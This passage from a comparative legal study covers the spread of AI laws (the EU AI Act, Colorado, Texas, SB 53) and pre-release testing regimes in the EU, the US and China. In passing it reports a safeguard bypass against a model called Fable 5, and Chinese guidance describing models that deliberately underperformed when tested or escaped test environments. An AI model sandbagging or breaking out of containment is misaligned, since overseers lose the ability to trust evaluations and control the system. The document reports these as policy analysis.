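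Dates can rule out copying but rarely prove it. Brazil's Congress had an AI bill in February 2020, fourteen months before the EU had a proposal, so that bill could not have copied the proposal. Colorado's governor signed an AI law in May 2024, four days before the EU gave its own Act final approval, but the law could still have borrowed from the European draft, which had been public for three years. Drafting papers that cite a foreign law and advisers who worked on both texts are stronger evidence of copying.

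Almada adds that a law can have influence without anyone copying its text. A country might sort AI uses into risk tiers and rely on technical standards, as the EU does, but write every article itself. By that measure the AI Act has influenced many countries. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* names Chile, Peru, Brazil and El Salvador. But risk tiers are so common that almost any AI law would count. A more informative measure is which countries have enacted the features that set the AI Act apart: its list of banned uses, its assessment of high-risk systems before sale, and its fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

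### The AI Act abroad

By a stricter test, few countries have copied the EU's AI Act. The think tank CEPA found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, though Peru stood out for its two AI laws and seventeen bills. Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches. CEPA's count predates Vietnam's law and includes a Canadian bill that had already lapsed. Norway is bringing the Act into its own law, but it had little choice because its treaty with the EU obliges it to adopt most single-market rules.

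| | Status | Main departure from the EU model |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | No banned uses, tiny fines |
| Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026 | Ministry must hear of medium-risk systems too |
| Peru | Regulation in force since 22 January 2026, phased in over one to four years | No penalties of its own |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in late 2024; still in the lower house in October 2026 | More stress on individual rights |
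| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Never enacted |

Vietnam is the best evidence for Watson. It is a one-party state whose law owes much to France and the Soviet Union, and it took a product-safety law from the EU. Rajah & Tann write that the law's drafters "lifted" many of the concepts. Providers classify their own systems, and high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before use. An outside body must assess some of these systems and providers can assess the rest themselves, much as in the EU.

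Vietnam also added its own controls. Providers must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before deploying even a medium-risk system, and the Prime Minister decides which systems need an outside assessor. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists increased state oversight among the domestic priorities behind the law. Much of the detail will come in government decrees, so it is too early to say whether a Vietnamese conformity assessment will resemble a European one.

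South Korea borrowed from several places. Its Act puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, the term used in Canada's bill, rather than "high-risk" AI, the EU's term. The Act's threshold for the most powerful systems is 10^26 operations, according to Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. This is the same as the American figure and ten times the EU's. Developers of high-impact systems don't need an outside audit. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), compared with €35 million or more in the EU.

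South Korea has put even that fine on hold. The ministry in charge wrote that its grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Local companies had asked for more time, and in a December 2025 survey 98% of 101 AI startups said they weren't ready. Lee adds that delays to the EU's own Act helped persuade the government to wait.

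Companies in South Korea still can't tell which systems count as high-impact, according to a November news report, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026). Legislators filed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would require developers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, and companies that offer AI services to add a visible label. The EU splits the duty similarly, so South Korea may yet gradually adopt the EU rules it first left out.

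Peru's list of banned AI uses partly resembles the EU's. According to Osterling's *Nuevo marco legal para la IA en el Perú* (2025), it covers manipulating people's decisions and, with exceptions, identifying them in public in real time by their faces or other biometric data. It also covers giving AI an autonomous capacity to kill, which the EU's AI Act doesn't ban because it leaves out military uses. Enforcement is the weak point, because the decree provides no new money and the office that supervises compliance can only report a breach to whichever other authority is competent. A bill now in Peru's Congress would make breaches punishable under the rules for each sector.

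Brazil's delay in passing its AI bill has more to do with its politicians than with the EU. Industry had already persuaded senators to soften some of the high-risk rules, according to CEPA. In June 2026 the president of the lower house postponed the vote until he had a deal with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later Congress postponed it again, until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

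Canada's bill failed because the prime minister had Parliament suspended in January 2025 as he prepared to resign, which ended all pending government bills. The AI minister appointed that May said Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation.

### Colorado's high-risk law

Colorado came closest to enacting an American version of the EU's high-risk rules. Its 2024 Act covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, schooling, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. The EU's list of high-risk uses covers many of the same fields. Like the EU, Colorado gave separate duties to the companies that build a system and those that use it. Companies using AI systems had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

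Colorado's legislators left out the central parts of the European scheme. Their Act did not require an assessment before sale or a mark showing that a system had passed, and it banned no uses outright. Bowen and Lölfing's *Patchwork vs Framework* describes the EU's risk tiers as conditions for entering the market and the American ones as triggers for enforcement afterwards. Instead of setting technical requirements, Colorado told companies to use "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by algorithm, a phrase familiar to American lawyers from negligence law. A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the problem and followed a recognised framework, such as the voluntary one from the federal standards agency. That defence served some of the same purposes as official technical standards in Europe.

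This was translation in Langer's sense, and most of it happened before the bill reached Colorado's legislature. The immediate model was a bill by James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who led a working group of legislators from many states. His bill failed in 2024 when Connecticut's governor threatened to veto it. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

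Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's version but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. He also supported a Republican plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that industry criticised the Act heavily and that legislators delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

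The federal government then also opposed the Act, which an executive order of December 2025 called "excessive State regulation" (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to have the Act declared unconstitutional, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, so the original Act never applied to anyone. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes the replacement as having broad bipartisan support.

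The replacement for the Colorado AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the yearly assessments, but keeps notices to consumers. It lets people who receive an adverse decision correct their data and ask for a human to review the decision. It is broader in one respect, because it also covers automated tools too simple to count as AI.

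The provisions that survived had American precedents. Lenders in the United States have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, and a creditor that already sends these explanations does not have to send a second set under the new law. This fits Kanda and Milhaupt's idea of micro-fit, that a new rule works best where it matches the law around it. But the sequence of events suggests that politics mattered more. Legislators also removed the reasonable care requirement, which was the most American part of the Act. The constitutional challenge was a legal obstacle, but they rewrote the Act before the court had decided the case.

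### Texas narrows its bill

Texas reached a similar result faster. In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed a bill much like Colorado's, with a duty of reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk systems. It also had a list of banned uses similar to the EU's. Business groups and free-market think tanks objected, and in March 2025 he filed a far narrower bill, which became law and took effect on 1 January 2026.

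According to Bowen and Lölfing, the remaining provisions of the Texas law require government agencies and health providers to tell people when they use AI. The law prohibits developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone do not prove a violation. Other bans cover AI used deliberately to incite self-harm or crime. Texan prosecutors must therefore prove intent, which the EU's bans generally do not require. Texas also gives companies 60 days to fix violations that can be fixed.

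Texas did adopt one European idea. It forbids government agencies to run harmful social scoring, which means rating citizens on their behaviour and treating them worse for a low score. The ban probably survived because no company stood to lose from it.

### The EU postpones its own high-risk rules

While other governments were deciding whether to copy the AI Act, the EU postponed the part they were most likely to copy. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states agreed on it on 7 May 2026. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

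| | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that spell out the Act's general requirements. Almada had named this dependence on European institutions as an obstacle to copying the Act, and it turned out to be an obstacle in Europe too.

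The postponement makes the model less attractive. Legislators in Brazil, for example, will have no European evidence before 2028 on whether the high-risk rules prevent harm or what they cost a small company. CEPA had already listed other deterrents, including the assessments companies must pay for before they earn anything and the Act's mix of product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes, which is so intricate that even European lawyers struggle with it.

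Vietnam may now apply the rules it copied from the EU before the EU does. Companies whose AI systems were already running in March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in medicine, education and finance. Both dates fall before the EU's new start date. Vietnamese officials will therefore have to decide what counts as an adequate assessment without European practice to guide them, and the two versions could diverge from the beginning.

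The delay matters less for frontier safety, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and the amendment did not change those dates. It also added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. But the countries that followed the EU mostly copied its treatment of risky uses and gave less attention to its rules for the most powerful models.

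### California's law in New York and Illinois

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has spread much faster than the AI Act. California adopted it in September 2025, and within ten months New York and Illinois had similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring both. This approach lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. An expert report commissioned by California's governor had set out the approach before the legislature acted.

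The people involved overlap, too. One contributor to the Carnegie report now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. The three state laws agree too closely to have been written independently, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests they were deliberately coordinated.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had finished its law. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that it be amended. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the law close to California's and dropped the ban on release. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", named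 after California's capital. Watson explained borrowing as a way to avoid the effort of writing a new rule, but New York had already written its own and gave up much of it.

A few things changed on the way:

- New York exempts universities doing research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that the territorial limit could help the law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine against state laws that burden trade between states.
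- New York left out California's protections for whistleblowers but created an oversight office.
- Illinois added independent audits, the first such duty in the country, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its duty to publish a safety framework won't start until the audits do, as Davis Wright Tremaine note.
- New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws. California's has no such general bar, and it lets whistleblowers sue employers who retaliate, according to Wilson Sonsini.

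All three states kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms. The states mostly changed who enforces the law and who can sue.

A shared legal tradition made this copying easier, but Colorado belongs to the same tradition and few others copied its law. The difference seems to be how much the laws required of companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's governor had vetoed a stricter frontier bill in 2024. A rule spreads easily when the companies it binds already do most of what it requires, but such a rule may change little.

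CSIS also found four measures for frontier developers that recur in American and international rules. These measures, too, likely have a common source. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and several had already done so. California's legislators and the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice could both draw on those documents, so their rules may be similar even if neither side copied the other.

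### Two draft laws by Chinese scholars

China has not adopted any foreign AI law whole, but two unofficial drafts by scholars give some idea of what Chinese lawyers would borrow. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published a model law in August 2023 and has revised it since. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and colleagues published a rival draft in March 2024.

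Both teams knew the EU's Act well. They proposed a single law for all kinds of AI, with heavier duties for the riskier kinds, but neither adopted the EU's tiers. The Academy's team proposed a "negative list" of AI that no one could develop or offer without a permit. Providers of other AI would only have to register. Chinese officials already used negative lists to control foreign investment. Zhang Linghan's team wrote special duties for "critical AI", a term that echoes the "critical information infrastructure" of China's Cybersecurity Law. Like the EU's high-risk category, critical AI includes systems that seriously affect people's rights. It also includes foundation models above a certain scale.

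Both drafts put a European purpose into a Chinese legal form, as Teubner would expect, and the drafters seemed to have little difficulty doing so. The stronger objections concerned policy. Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University in Beijing, argued in 2024 that the risks of AI depend too much on the setting for one general scheme to work, and that China should keep regulating particular uses. Others worried that a broad law would slow Chinese companies down while American ones pulled ahead. The drafters tried to address that worry by including provisions to promote the industry in both drafts. The draft by Zhang Linghan's team would also have let developers train models on copyrighted works under certain conditions, which is closer to American arguments about fair use than to the EU's opt-out for copyright holders.

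Research on how China makes its AI rules helps explain why scholars' ideas matter even when their drafts don't become law. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment traced the 2022 rules on deepfakes back through ministries, think tanks and companies. Researchers at Tencent had promoted the milder term "deep synthesis", and the regulators adopted it. A foreign idea can enter in the same way if someone in China finds it useful and has influence with a ministry. The 2022 rules also required labels on some synthetic content before the EU had finished its own labelling duty, so ideas don't necessarily flow only towards China.

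China has moved more slowly toward an official AI law. Its cabinet included an AI bill in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, left it out in 2025 and took the subject up again in 2026. The government had apparently changed its view of how much regulation the industry could bear, while Chinese legal doctrine had stayed the same.

### Politics stopped more copies than doctrine did

Politics is the most common obstacle. Companies and their allies in government weakened or defeated the EU-style rules in Colorado and Texas, softened them in Brazil, and helped suspend the fines in South Korea. Timing is the second most common, and it is hard to separate from politics. Canada's bill ran out of time because a prime minister was leaving, and Brazil's had to wait for an election. The EU's late standards are the clearest case of timing alone, though companies were lobbying for a delay there too.

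Legal doctrine mostly changed the form of what lawmakers borrowed. It led Colorado to adopt a duty of reasonable care and Chinese drafters to use a negative list, but it did not stop Vietnam from adopting conformity assessment. Watson was right that legal tradition is a weak barrier to borrowing, but he overestimated how much lawmakers would copy when organised companies were watching, as they rarely were with the private law rules he studied.

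Doctrine may still have done more to prevent copying than these cases show, because lawmakers rarely propose rules they think their legal system couldn't absorb. A count of failed bills misses rules that nobody tried to borrow. Colorado's legislators, for example, left out assessment before sale from the start, so lobbyists didn't have to defeat it.

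## Safety evaluations: who tests, under what authority, and what a bad result triggers

Frontier models now normally undergo some form of testing before release in all three systems. The systems differ mainly in what happens after the test.

Suppose a developer tests a new model a month before its planned release. A tester who has never attacked a computer asks the model for help doing so. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in widely used server software and writes code that exploits it.

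| | Who tests | For what | Who sees the results | Can officials stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office can test too | Systemic risks, including cyberattacks | AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | No approval needed, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |
| California | Developer | Catastrophic risks, narrowly defined | The public, in summary | No |
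| US federal government | National Security Agency and others, if the developer agrees | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Government; the benchmark is classified | Not under the order on testing, but export controls had that effect in June 2026 |
| China | Provider, then the regulator | Mostly content | Regulator | Yes, for services offered to the public |

### The EU lets the developer decide first

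The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The Act sets no pass mark and doesn't require anyone to approve the release, which is unusual for a law that grew out of product safety.

The Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Companies that sign it must examine four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They write a safety framework that defines levels of each risk and explains which they consider acceptable. In the example, the developer would compare the result with its own levels for cyberattacks. If the risk was too high, it would have to add safeguards and test again, or hold the model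 back. It would normally also need independent evaluators, unless the model was clearly as safe as one already assessed or the developer had looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

The developer must send the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for going ahead, normally by the time it releases the model. Officials may therefore not start reading the report until customers are using the model. They should at least know that the model is coming, because the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass the computing threshold.

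Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to enforce these duties. Through the AI Office it can demand documents, obtain access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it. If the tests raise a serious and well-supported concern, it can require more safeguards. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that stay outside the Code, as Meta did in 2025, are subject to the same powers and have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

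A withdrawal order would have to satisfy the EU principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to suit its aim and go no further than necessary. A 2002 case suggests how judges might apply it. The EU had banned a Pfizer antibiotic from animal feed because this use might make human infections harder to treat. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the court upheld the ban. It held that regulators may act before the proof is complete, though they need a scientific assessment and can't rely on a purely hypothetical risk. A test in which a model wrote a working cyberattack would meet that standard fairly easily. The Commission would find it harder to explain why it hadn't first tried a milder measure, such as a stronger filter on requests about hacking.

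Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than developers sometimes suggest. The Act provides for the AI Office to receive them and requires it to keep them confidential, so they mainly limit what outsiders can learn. But in 2020 the Court of Justice let the EU's medicines regulator release a company's clinical study report, because the company had not shown specifically how publication would harm it. The case for keeping a report on cyberattacks secret is stronger, since attackers could learn from it.

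### California requires publication

SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The statute doesn't prescribe any test, but these developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and how the results affect their decision to release a model. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the tests, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

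The model in the example might not pose a catastrophic risk as California defines it. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with biological and similar weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model itself carries them out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that helps a novice break into a hospital's network seems to fall outside the definition as long as the novice stays in charge. The harm must also include more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

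A developer's own promises may go further. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. If a developer's framework covers such attacks and promises to hold back a model that can help with them, releasing the model could break the law. The Attorney General could then sue for up to $1 million. The developer could instead change its framework and publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop the release.

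The First Amendment to the US Constitution helps explain why American laws require so little. It protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Since a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, courts have been fairly tolerant of laws that require businesses to state plain facts, but much less tolerant of laws that require them to give an opinion.

In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states blocked parts of two Californian laws on this ground. One made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The other made online businesses assess and report to the state whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The second law is uncomfortably similar to SB 53, which also makes companies write down a judgement about the dangers of their own products.

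California has a good reply. Both of the blocked duties concerned mostly legal speech, and the court suspected the state of using reports to discourage it. Whether a model can break into a server is a technical question that does not depend on anyone's view of acceptable speech. SB 53 also lets developers withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger security. A court would probably be more willing to uphold a duty to publish a test score than a duty to declare a product dangerous. The Chinese rules and the AI Act do not have to make this distinction, so a drafter who copied their risk assessments into American law could easily miss it.

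### Washington's voluntary tests

The US federal government took up pre-release testing on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide, with the help of a classified benchmark, when a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", which they choose together with officials.

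The NSA would very likely be interested in the model from the example. But the order sets no consequence for a bad result, and it expressly rules out reading this part as authorizing compulsory licensing. It also covers only cyberattacks, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects to the choice of agency because the order leaves the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's established team of model evaluators, in a supporting role. Six days after the order, Heath (2026) made a broader criticism in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, arguing that the order rests on executive discretion and is an attempt to avoid both ordinary rulemaking and the courts.

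### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Four days after Heath's article, the government showed how much discretion it had. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreign nationals living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

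The letter followed a test in which researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex (2026), which published Anthropic's later statement. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute over how much this mattered. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as a narrow trick, essentially asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

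Two governments, the American and the British, tested Fable 5 before its launch with Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic said that they and other testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. CEPA objected that officials had disabled a model they had already reviewed, within a day of a complaint from another company. The earlier tests gave Anthropic no legal protection, because no law specified what effect passing them would have.

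The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Using one to impose a ban on every foreigner in the world was new. The department doesn't have to publish these letters or consult anyone before sending them.

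The legal basis was also new in two other ways, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It had also said, in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

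A customer of Anthropic's with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive went beyond the department's powers. Such a claim is harder to win than it would be against most agencies, because Congress exempted decisions under the export control statute from most of the general law on administrative procedure, including its provisions on court review. Judges can still hear claims that an order violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds the statute. But the courts' power over regulators, which is important in the rest of American safety law, is weak in export control, the field the government chose to act under.

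Free speech might be a better argument. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged a rule that he needed an export licence to publish encryption code. A panel of federal appeal judges agreed in 1999 that the rule was a prior restraint, a requirement of official permission before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The court then withdrew the decision to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a final ruling. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that it is still unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only limited room to regulate models whose weights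 anyone can download. The free-speech argument is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, as Fable 5 did.

The dispute ended before any court settled these questions. The Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and ended the controls altogether on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

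### A licence in all but name

Other developers learned from this. OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 model, but when it announced the model on 26 June, it gave access only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had shared their names with officials. The government cleared a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. The think tank has long opposed the president, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

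The White House says it completed its voluntary framework for testing AI models on 1 August, but it has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the campaign group Protect Democracy filed a month later to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

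The secrecy also affects other countries. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists, among other unknowns, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, tests like the British one on Fable 5 might not happen again.

By the summer of 2026 the United States had something close to the launch licence that Zhang saw in China, at least for its most capable models. American officials had not copied China; they had used an existing statute to respond to a new danger. Siegmann and Anderljung warned about this kind of resemblance without borrowing.

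### China's filing system and its question banks

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public first assesses the service itself or pays someone else to do it. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which can test the model with its own questions before the national office decides. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this process.

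The tests are far more specific than anything in European or American law. The national standards committee known as TC260 set them out in a technical document of February 2024, on which the current national standard builds. These were the main minimum requirements:

| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on the 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
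| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops companies from making a chatbot politically safe by having it refuse to discuss anything about China, which would leave it of little use. The test's question bank must therefore include harmless questions about the country's political system, history and ethnic groups.

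The model in the example could pass all four tests. None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with cyberattacks. The 2024 document told providers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for people misusing models to write malware or make biological weapons, but it set no number of test questions or pass mark for these dangers.

A newer benchmark may not fill the gap. A research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July to build it, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will test for 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, so the centre is probably working from the same list. The tests will include attempts to get round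 a model's safeguards, which is at least close to what Amazon's researchers did.

Chinese officials know about these risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) warns that an attacker can now launch a complex cyberattack by giving instructions in ordinary language. It also describes models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, and others that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

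The Chinese government issued the framework at the opening of its yearly cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework is guidance and doesn't change the pass marks for a filing. It also lists foreign export controls, the tool Washington used to deal with an unsafe model, as a safety risk because they can cut off China's supply of chips and software.

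The missing test might not protect the developer in the example, because the Cyberspace Administration can delay a filing for reasons that appear in no standard. If the agency learned of the result and was worried, the service would not launch. The developer could still use the model internally or offer it only abroad, since the 2023 rules cover services for the public in mainland China. The rules focus on services rather than models, so it is less clear what they require of a company that only publishes its model's weights.

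China's 2021 rule on software flaws might have more effect. The maker of the server software would have to report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Whoever found the flaw generally could not give the details to any foreign organisation except the maker, or publish them before a fix was ready. The state could therefore learn about the flaw quickly without learning anything about the model that found it.

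A company that disagreed with the Cyberspace Administration would get little help from the courts. A 2003 law bars ministries from creating licences through their own rules. The rules on generative AI are ministry rules, and they formally require a "filing", a word that suggests record-keeping. An application can be left pending without a formal refusal that the company could challenge. The company could sue over the delay, but it would be suing the agency that has to clear its next product. Neither China nor the United States calls its control a licence, which makes the control harder to contest in both countries.

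### How environmental impact assessment changed as it spread

In environmental law, a duty to test before acting has spread from the United States to most of the world, including Europe and China. The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in December 1969. Before a federal agency builds a dam or permits a mine, it must study the likely effects on the environment and publish a detailed statement. The European Community adopted the idea in a 1985 directive. China had required some assessments since 1979 and passed a full statute in 2002.

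The American Act contains no penalties and doesn't mention lawsuits, but judges made it enforceable. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the Atomic Energy Commission, which had been licensing nuclear plants without properly weighing environmental harm. Environmental groups soon learned to delay projects by challenging the environmental impact statement in court, but they could win only delay and a better study. In a 1989 case about a ski resort, the Supreme Court held that the Act allows an agency to make an unwise decision as long as it is an informed one.

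Agencies responded much as Teubner would have predicted, by writing their statements for judges. Between 2010 and 2018 they took an average of four and a half years to finish a full statement, and the final versions were more than 600 pages long. In 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer much more to agencies in these cases.

Europe made the same study part of the permit process. Member states already required permission for large projects, both public and private, so the directive made the developer supply the information and the authority take it into account before giving consent. Lawsuits came later and met local resistance. German law let environmental groups challenge a permit only under rules that protected individuals, which excluded most rules about nature. In 2011 the Court of Justice held, in a case about a coal-fired power station, that this was too narrow. A common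 court thus made national practice more similar, as it had with good faith in consumer contracts.

China went furthest towards requiring approval. Under the 2002 law, nobody may start building until the environmental authorities have approved the assessment. On paper this is stronger than the American Act, which never lets an agency's environmental findings block a project by themselves. In practice, the local officials who gave approval often answered to leaders who wanted the project. At first, a company that had started building without an assessment could usually complete the paperwork afterwards. In January 2005 the national regulator halted 30 large projects, several of them dams and power stations, for starting without approval. The maximum fine was 200,000 yuan, about $24,000, and most of the projects went ahead once they had completed the paperwork. In 2016 parliament removed the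 option of completing it late and raised the fine to between 1% and 5% of the project's cost.

The quality of the assessments was a separate problem. Developers chose and paid the assessors, many of whom belonged to the same environmental agencies that approved their work. In 2015 the ministry ordered such assessors to cut their ties with it. In 2020 a draft assessment for a shipping channel in Shenzhen mentioned Zhanjiang, a port several hundred kilometres away, 35 times, evidently because its writers had copied from another report. Members of the public noticed during the comment period, and the city abandoned the project. Since 2021 assessors who knowingly falsify a report have risked prison.

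Careful Chinese assessments don't make the news, so these scandals don't prove that the assessments are generally worthless. Courts have occasionally intervened. In 2020, judges in Yunnan stopped work on an approved dam that threatened the habitat of the endangered green peacock, after a Chinese environmental group sued. But a system that depends on approval needs officials who are willing to refuse it, and outsiders have few ways to replace an official who won't.

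AI testing already has some of the same weaknesses. A Chinese chatbot provider can test itself or hire its assessor, and it knows the 31 risks and the pass marks in advance. European developers also choose their outside evaluators. A resident can easily spot a copied paragraph about the wrong harbour, but nobody outside a laboratory can tell that its cyberattack tests were too easy unless they can repeat them.

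### The tests moved further than the consequences

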